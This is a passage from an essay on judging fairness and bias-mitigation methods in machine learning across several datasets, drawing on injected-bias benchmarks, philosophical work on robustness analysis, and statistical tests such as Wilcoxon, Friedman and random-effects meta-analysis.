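A finding that missing groups hardly matter may also be specific to tables. In 2021, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, built an artificial image dataset in which they could set the size of a group separately from its link to the outcome. The images are handwritten digits, even digits count as "eligible", and the group is the background colour, blue or red. They trained about 3,000 models and always tested on equal numbers of every combination. These are the averages of the gaps in true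 and false positive rates:

| Blue share of even / odd training images | Simple network, no debiasing | Convolutional network, no debiasing | Simple network with adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1% / 1% | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 1% / 99% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

With 1% blue images, a researcher would call the simple network far more biased than the convolutional one. In the last row, where colour almost determines eligibility, the two are equally bad. The experiment deliberately produces an interaction between architecture and data, and its cause is known.

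Rarity mattered more for the simple network than in the tables of Ceccon and colleagues. Perhaps this is because a new background changes every image, while a rule learned from men's records largely works for women's. The fourth row is a form of malicious selection and matches a strength of about 0.9 on the scale of Legast and colleagues, where their student models also began to fail.

Two details weaken the benchmark. For each measure, Reddy and colleagues report the best test-set value across all settings, which favors methods with more settings to choose from. They also tried to repeat the experiment on the Adult dataset with age groups of different sizes, but had to change which ages counted as "disadvantaged". These were 25 to 43 in the balanced version and 71 to 74 in the version where the group was rarest, which left 208 people for testing.

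Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested debiasing methods on four real datasets and one artificial one, using 110 bias settings for each. In 100 settings they removed different shares of the disadvantaged group's positive and negative cases, and in the other ten they flipped positive outcomes to negative. Many methods got much worse as the bias grew, and a plain logistic regression trained on the undistorted data was often fairer and more accurate than debiased models trained on distorted data. Reweighing and two related methods stayed stable.

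They also prove that removing cases can multiply the loss that reweighing minimises by at most $4/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the number of cases in the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by the number in the largest. On Adult, $\alpha$ is 1,769/22,732, so the bound is about 51, which is too loose to explain the stability there.

Reweighing also worked well against selection bias in the student data, but it did worse than expected in the artificial data of Favier and colleagues, who suspect that their use of random forests was the cause. The student experiment also used random forests, so that can't be the whole explanation. Even when the bias is known, then, one starting dataset isn't enough to rank methods.

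### Whether the starting world is fair

The data may already be biased before the experiment adds any bias. Ceccon and colleagues say that by "unbiased" they mean a random sample of the original dataset, which for COMPAS is a sample of arrests. Equal pass rates don't prove fairness, since two biases can cancel each other out.

Legast and colleagues reply that their experiment compares a starting world with a distorted version of it, and that this comparison is valid even if the starting world isn't perfect. The comparison can show whether a method undoes a particular distortion, but not whether the result is fair. Suppose the starting records already miss 100 of group B's 400 qualified people, and a researcher hides another 60. A method that brings the number back to 300 gets a perfect score, while one that finds all 400 is marked down for overcorrecting. The objection is therefore much more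 serious for COMPAS than for exam results with almost no gap.

### Whether invented bias resembles real bias

Injected bias is also simpler than real bias. Under Favier and colleagues' definitions, mistakes depend only on group and true outcome, so the repair is to use a different cutoff for each group. If a single office wrongly rejected all 100 people in the opening example, lowering the cutoff for everyone in group B could approve unqualified people elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues concede that their method can't recreate real bias. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), which found that enforcing parity on wrongly labelled data can do harm, also lists its reliance on artificial errors as a limitation.

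A developer cannot tell the size of the bias from the data alone. In a small example by Favier and colleagues, 50 of 90 men and 40 of 90 women are recorded as successful. If men and women truly succeed at the same rate and label bias is the only problem, that rate could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

The best reply to this objection uses school records that contain both people's guesses about how each pupil would do and the pupils' actual results. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on the guesses, which contain whatever prejudices the guessers had, and tested them on the actual results. As with injected bias, some methods that looked good when judged by the guesses did worse when judged by the results, so the reversal doesn't depend on an artificial distortion.

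But this dataset covers only 856 pupils, and Defrance and colleagues accept that the actual results probably contain some bias too. Such datasets are rare. A bank or employer could make one by having several people re-examine a random sample of old applications without seeing names or the original decisions. This would reveal some errors in past judgments, but not how rejected applicants would have done.

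## What agreement and disagreement between datasets prove

A conclusion can be fairly safe when three datasets with unrelated faults support it, but a fault shared by ten datasets can produce the same wrong result in all of them. Philosophers of science have studied this difference since the 1960s under the name robustness analysis. They wrote mostly about ecological models and physics experiments, but most of their arguments also apply to datasets.

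### Independent lies

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements. Biologists simplify instead, but then can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If they all lead to a similar result, it probably depends on the shared assumption.

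One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. The first model allowed only two kinds of environment, the second allowed a continuous range, and the third added simple genetics, which the other two ignored. All three supported the claim. A second claim, that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations, did worse. It follows from the standard equation for a population $x$ that grows at rate $r$ towards a limit $K$:

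$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{rx(K-x)}{K}$$

If predators also remove a share $p$ of the population, we subtract $px$ from the right-hand side. The population then settles at $K(1-p/r)$, which rises with $r$, so the claim reverses. Levins called the claim fragile and refused to treat it as a biological fact.

In a study of bias, the architecture corresponds to the shared assumption, and each dataset, with its own cleaning and coding, to one set of simplifications. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extended the method from models to instruments, experiments and psychological tests, and described it in four steps. Researchers analyse several independent routes to a result, look for what stays the same, find the conditions under which it does, and explain the cases where it doesn't. Papers on debiasing methods often stop after the second step.

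Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that "robustness" covers several ideas with different justifications. A conclusion may survive changes in the analyst's choices, several derivations may lead to the same result, several instruments may give the same reading, or a relationship may be stable in the way that causal relationships are and mere correlations aren't. An argument for one doesn't automatically support the others. For example, a multiverse analysis of one census table can show that a conclusion survives changes in the analyst's choices, but not that it would hold in a different population.

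### Agreement among models that are all false

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to Levins's method. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, sets out their argument as three cases. If biologists know that one of their models is true, and all the models imply a result, the result is true. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, the agreement doesn't prove the result. According to Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, the critics saw the method as a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances.

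Levins replied that a useful model is partly true and partly false, and that the aim is to find out what follows from the true part. Call the shared part $C$, the parts that vary $V_1, V_2, \dots$, and the result $R$. If $C$ leads to $R$ together with each of the varying parts, then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } \dots) \Rightarrow R$$

If the parts that vary cover every possibility, $C$ alone is enough to produce $R$. If they don't, confidence that $C$ usually leads to $R$ should grow with the range they cover. When every test set consists of celebrity photographs, $C$ includes the photographs as well as the architecture, so agreement supports only a claim about the two together.

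The objection is weaker for datasets than for ecological models. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, points out that an experimental result is itself evidence about the world. Agreement between experiments therefore adds evidence directly, while agreement between models can add it only indirectly. A gap measured on Portuguese bank customers is an observation of how a model treated those customers.

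But the problem returns when someone uses the results to predict what will happen in a new place. None of the public datasets is drawn from a Brazilian bank's applicants, just as none of the models is the real ecosystem. In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) discuss a simulation in which people move house if too few neighbours belong to their own group. A result that holds however far the simulated people can see supports a conclusion about real cities only if there is reason to believe that the correct model is among those tested. Similarly, the bank needs reason to believe that its applicants fall within the range that the datasets cover.

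### When three datasets count as one

Suppose that architecture A isn't really more biased than architecture B, but that some artefact, such as poor photographs of one group, would make it look more biased with a chance of 0.3 on any dataset. If the artefact arises independently in each of three datasets, the chance that all three show the false result is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

If the artefact has the same cause in all three datasets, for instance because their photographs came from the same website, the chance stays near 0.3, because the other two datasets have the artefact whenever the first one does.

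Suppose a reader starts out giving even odds to a real difference and an artefact and, for simplicity, that a real difference would always show up. After one dataset, the probability that the difference is real is $1/(1+0.3)$, or 0.77. After three independent datasets it rises to $1/(1+0.027)$, or 0.97, but after three that share the cause of the artefact it is still 0.77.

Researchers can rarely be certain that datasets are independent, and even a small chance that they aren't limits what their agreement can prove. If there is a 10% chance that the three datasets share the cause, the chance of a false agreement is $0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.027$, or about 0.054, twice the figure for independent datasets. With ten datasets, it would fall only to about 0.03, because the first term doesn't shrink. Beyond a handful of datasets, checking where they come from is more useful than adding another.

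Wimsatt calls the resulting mistake illusory robustness, and warns that good researchers can miss it for a long time. For example, critics have attacked the validity of IQ scales by arguing that the supposedly independent tests aren't independent. In bias research, datasets can depend on each other because they contain the same records under different names, because the institutions that kept them shared a prejudice, or because every model started from the same pretraining images. Using the same code and tuning on every dataset can also introduce a common error, even if the datasets are unrelated.

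### What a new dataset has to rule out

Demanding complete independence would disqualify a lot of good evidence, though. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) shows this with the history of Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected the unusual shape of that plant's pollen, but pollen from other plants also moved. To test whether the motion came from something alive, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. In the early 20th century, physicists concluded that moving molecules in the liquid caused the motion.

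These experiments were far from independent. They used the same liquid and much the same equipment, so evidence that one was misleading would be good reason to doubt the others. They were still valuable because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Schupbach makes this the criterion for a useful new test, in which the favoured explanation should lead us to expect the result and a rival should lead us to expect its absence.

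Schupbach measures how strongly an explanation $h$ accounts for an observation $e$ with

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \text{not } e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \text{not } e)}$$

This measure runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if the observation has no bearing on the explanation. Suppose several celebrity datasets show a larger gap for architecture A, and two explanations remain equally likely: either A's design causes the gap, or something about celebrity photographs does. Both explanations predict the same result on another celebrity dataset with a probability of, say, 0.9, so finding it leaves each explanation at 0.5 and the measure is zero. On passport photographs, the first explanation still predicts the result with a probability of 0.9, but the second gives it a probability of only 0.1. Finding it there raises the probability of the first explanation to 0.9, and the measure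 is 0.8.

A dataset is therefore useful or redundant only in relation to a particular rival:

| Rival explanation for A's larger gap | Test that could rule it out | Test that leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|
| The groups have different base rates | A sample with equal base rates | Another income table in which men earn more |
| A does badly on celebrity photographs in particular | Passport or police photographs | Another celebrity collection |
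| The recorded outcomes are wrong for one group | Records that several people have re-examined | Records from an institution with the same habits |
| A's pretraining images left some people out | Both architectures, pretrained again on other images | A new test set for the same pretrained networks |
| Chance in a small sample | A larger sample from the same population | A new split of the same records |

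Lehtinen notes a weakness in Schupbach's formal treatment: it assumes that the new test will almost certainly show the result if the favoured explanation is right. Tests of bias are rarely that reliable. If the passport dataset is so small that a real difference would show up only half the time, the absence of the result lowers the probability that A's design is responsible from 0.5 to 0.36. With a dataset large enough to show a real difference 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 0.1.

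Lehtinen also proposes that if researchers can get a result without some component, they should be less confident that the component is necessary. Someone who blames transformers for a gap between women and men should therefore also test convolutional networks. If these have the same gap on every dataset, adding datasets won't strengthen the claim that transformers cause it.

The best choice of datasets depends on whether the results agree. If results on Adult, chest X-rays and résumés agree, they rule out many rival explanations at once, because the datasets have so little in common. If the results disagree, the datasets differ in too many ways for a researcher to find the cause. A disagreement is much easier to explain when two datasets differ in only one respect, such as photographs of the same patients taken with two kinds of camera.

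A failure to reproduce a result can teach researchers more than another success. Houkes and colleagues describe models of how scientists share information. Several models agreed, but one built on a different framework did not reproduce the result. Its builders traced the failure to assumptions that the earlier models lacked, and so learned more about when the earlier result holds. Similarly, if a debiasing method fails on one dataset out of ten, researchers can learn more about when the method works by investigating that failure instead of only reporting the average.

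### Counting wins and losses

The simplest statistical check looks only at which of two models has the larger gap on each dataset. If this were a coin toss, two datasets would agree half the time, so a paper that replicates its finding on one more dataset has passed a very easy test. The chance that $n$ datasets all agree, in either direction, is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If A had the larger gap in exactly half of all possible datasets, the chance that five random ones would all agree is 0.0625, and for six it is 0.031. So it takes six independent datasets that all agree to pass a two-sided sign test at the usual 5% level, or nine if one disagrees. The test often misses real differences. For example, if A had the larger gap in 80% of all possible datasets, six random ones would all agree only 26% of the time.

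The test also assumes that the researchers chose the datasets before they saw the results. If a method has no effect, at least three of ten datasets will still favour it about 95% of the time, and a paper that reports only those three will make it look consistently successful. Overlap between datasets can also make chance agreement seem less likely than it is. The six accuracy tests that Dooley and colleagues used for their searched face networks came from three collections of people. If tests from the same collection always agreed with one another, the probability of all six agreeing by chance would be 0.25 instead of 0.031.

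Janez Demšar's 2006 paper *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* recommends tests that use more of the information. They treat each dataset as one observation, so repeating the training 50 times on a dataset gives a more reliable score for that dataset but doesn't increase the sample size. For two models, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test. Take five invented datasets and subtract B's gap from A's:

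$$-0.05, \quad -0.04, \quad -0.01, \quad +0.02, \quad -0.06$$

Negative differences mean that A has the smaller gap. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so 0.01 gets rank 1 and 0.06 gets rank 5. The only positive difference has rank 2, and the ranks of the negative ones add up to 13. Of the 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to five ranks, six are at least this lopsided in either direction, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19. Even if all five differences were negative, the p-value would be 0.0625, so with five datasets this test can never give a significant result at the 5% level, however large the differences are.

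The Wilcoxon test has an advantage over the sign test when the exceptions are small. If A has the smaller gap on six of seven datasets, and the difference is smallest on the seventh, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.03, compared with 0.125 for the sign test.

For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the $k$ models on each of $N$ datasets, calculates each model's average rank $R_j$, and measures how far these averages are from being equal:

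$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

Suppose three models finish in the order A, B, C on five datasets and in the reverse order on a sixth. Their average ranks are 1.33, 2 and 2.67, and the Friedman statistic is 5.33, with a p-value of about 0.07. One reversal in six datasets is therefore enough to prevent a significant result at the 0.05 level. If the Friedman test does find a difference, a follow-up test compares pairs of models and treats two models as different only if their average ranks are at least a minimum distance apart. Zong and colleagues used this method on medical images.

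Rank tests treat differences of 0.001 and 0.1 the same if they produce the same order. They test only whether one model tends to rank higher on datasets like these, not how large its advantage is or how much it varies.

### The average and the next dataset

A random-effects analysis estimates the average difference between the two models and how much that difference varies across datasets. It assumes that each dataset has its own true difference, and that these true differences vary around an average. The measured differences therefore vary both because the true differences do and because each dataset has sampling error.

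Take the five differences again, and suppose each has a standard error of 0.02. Their average $\bar d$ is −0.028. The variance of the measured differences $d_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2 = 0.00107$$

Sampling error accounts for $0.02^2$, or 0.0004, of this variance. The remaining 0.00067 is the estimated variance of the true differences, usually written $\tau^2$, so their standard deviation $\tau$ is about 0.026. That is almost as large as the average difference.

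The standard error of the average is $\sqrt{0.00107/5}$, or 0.0146, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.057 to 0.001. The estimate favors A, but the interval just includes zero. With so few datasets, many statisticians would use a wider interval, from about −0.069 to 0.013. An analyst who ignored the variation between datasets would get an interval of −0.046 to −0.010 and report a clear advantage for A.

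To predict the true difference on a new dataset, one has to add the variation between datasets to the uncertainty about the average:

$$-0.028 \pm 3.18 \times \sqrt{0.00067 + 0.0146^2}$$

The 3.18 comes from a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common choice for five datasets. The resulting interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.07, so on the next dataset A could be much less biased than B or noticeably more biased. If the estimates are accurate, the chance that A is more biased there is about one in five.

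Adding datasets narrows the interval for the average much more than the range for the next dataset. With 50 datasets that vary just as much, the interval for the average would shrink to between −0.037 and −0.019, leaving no reasonable doubt that A has an advantage on average. The range for the next dataset would still run from −0.081 to 0.025, and no number of datasets can make it much narrower, because the true differences vary. Researchers who report only the average and its interval leave out this range, which matters most to someone about to use the model somewhere new.

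These calculations also assume that the datasets are a random sample from a wider population of datasets. Public datasets come from institutions that kept records and agreed to release them, so the "next dataset" in the formula is the next public dataset of the same sort. A lender's applicants may differ from these datasets more than the datasets differ from one another.

### Four patterns and three claims

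A doctoral thesis on evidence for policy, *Robustness, evidence, and uncertainty*, argues that comparing models can be informative even if they agree only in part or cover only some of the possibilities. The same is true of datasets, but what a comparison shows depends on the claim. Every row of the table except the last assumes that each dataset is large enough to measure the difference reasonably well.

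| Pattern across datasets | "Architecture A causes bias" | "This debiasing method works in general" | "It will work in this deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign, similar size | Supported, if the datasets rule out the main rivals. Open: a cause that all the datasets share. | Supported for similar populations. Open: whether the recorded outcomes are right. | A fair forecast. Open: whether the deployment resembles the datasets. |
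| Same sign, different size | The design contributes, but the data determine how much. Open: which property of the data matters. | It usually helps. Open: how much, and whether the gain justifies any lost accuracy. | The direction is a reasonable guess. Open: the size, which could be close to zero. |
| Reversed sign | The design has no fixed effect. Open: when A is worse. | False as a general claim. Open: whether it works under conditions that someone can identify. | No forecast without knowing what causes the reversal and checking for it locally. |
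| No clear difference | With narrow intervals, any effect is small. With wide ones, everything is open. | The same. | With narrow intervals, expect little benefit. With wide ones, test locally. |

People use "causes" for two different claims. The first is that replacing architecture B with A caused a larger gap on a particular dataset, which a team can show by training both many times on the same data and finding that A's gap is larger on average. The second is that the bias is a fixed property of the architecture. If the order reverses on another dataset, the first claim still holds but the second doesn't, because the effect of the replacement depends on the data. People who disagree over whether bias is "inherent" in a design often have different claims in mind.

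One real counterexample refutes a claim about all datasets, but a reversed sign may come from noise. Among the five invented differences, the +0.02 is only one standard error from zero, so the true difference on that dataset could easily be zero or slightly negative. The evidence that the size of the difference varies between datasets (a standard test gives a p-value of 0.03) is stronger than the evidence that its sign does. A team that finds a reversal should repeat the experiment on that dataset with more records or more training runs before announcing it.

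Successes, in contrast, can't prove that a method always works. If a method helps on all of $n$ independent datasets, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For five datasets, this limit is 45%. Even if a method had helped on all 22 sources in the FairGround corpus, the limit would be about 13%, and it would apply only to datasets like those in the corpus.

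Null results are the easiest to misread. Suppose five datasets each show a difference of −0.03 with a standard error of 0.02. None is significant alone, so a quick reader would count five failures to find a difference. But if the true difference is the same everywhere, the average has a standard error of 0.009, and the five results together are strong evidence of a difference. To establish that there is no important difference, researchers have to decide what size would matter, say 0.02, and show that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02. A measured difference of zero with a standard error of 0.005 meets this test, but with a standard error of 0.03 it is compatible with a true difference of 0.05 in either direction.

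### Many convenient datasets or one relevant one

A bank choosing between A and B for its own applicants can use evidence from the public datasets and from its own records. In the random-effects analysis, the forecast for a new population based on the five public datasets has a standard error of about 0.030. With an unlimited number of public datasets, the standard error would still be 0.026, the standard deviation of the true differences. One local test with a standard error below 0.026 therefore gives the bank more information about its own applicants than any number of public datasets.

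Such a test doesn't need a huge sample if the bank runs both models on the same people. If exactly one model is right for a share $d$ of the people in each of two groups of size $n$, the standard error of the difference between the models' accuracy gaps is roughly $\sqrt{2d/n}$. With $d = 0.10$, about 300 people per group give a standard error of about 0.026. To compare gaps in true positive rates with the same precision, the bank needs about 300 people with a positive outcome in each group, and they can be far harder to find.

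The bank can also combine the two estimates by weighting each by one over its squared standard error. If its own test gives +0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, and the forecast from the public datasets is −0.028 with a standard error of 0.030, the local result gets about 69% of the weight. The combined estimate is −0.002 with a standard error of 0.017, so the bank has little reason to prefer either model based on bias. This calculation assumes that the bank is typical of the population that the public datasets represent. If it isn't, the local result should get more weight.

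This assumption is related to an objection that Harris (2025) raises to Schupbach's account in *Robustness Reexamined*. Harris accepts the account for experiments like Brown's, where the favoured explanation directly explains every result. The movement of molecules explains why both pollen and a powdered mineral move. But when models of an epidemic agree that a measure will work, the hypothesis of interest is that it will work in the real world, and this can't by itself explain why the models agree. Harris compares this to reading a bathroom scale, where the explanation for the number includes both the person's weight and the fact that the scale works.

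The same reasoning applies to the claim that a debiasing method will work in one particular deployment. How the method will perform at a hospital next year doesn't explain its results on public datasets this year, so the hospital also needs evidence that those datasets are good indicators of what happens at similar hospitals. On chest X-rays, where researchers could check this, gaps on the original data were often poor guides to gaps elsewhere. Hospitals that have already tested a method locally can provide such evidence by reporting how well the public results predicted their own.

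Testing on a broad collection of datasets is more useful to people who don't have a particular population in mind. Researchers proposing a new method, and companies selling a model to customers they haven't met, need to know how often it fails and under what conditions. A broad collection helps them find failures, especially if its datasets were chosen because methods disagree on them, but it doesn't show whether the model will fail for a particular customer.

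One dataset is enough to refute a claim that a method always narrows the gap, if the failure is larger than the noise. It is also enough to show that changing the architecture changes the gap in one population, or to audit one system on its own population. For example, when an employer checks its own screening software, the conclusion is about its own applicants, so results on other employers' applicants matter little.

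The audit's dataset has to meet stricter conditions. It should be a random sample of the people the system decides about, including those it refuses, with enough members of the smallest group to give a useful margin of error. If the outcome data isn't reliable for every group, the auditor should choose a measure that doesn't need it, such as the gap in approval rates or a paired test with changed names.

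An audit, like a paired test of a screening model, goes out of date when the system or its applicants change. The employer should also repeat it at fixed intervals, with the same measures each time, to catch unnoticed changes.
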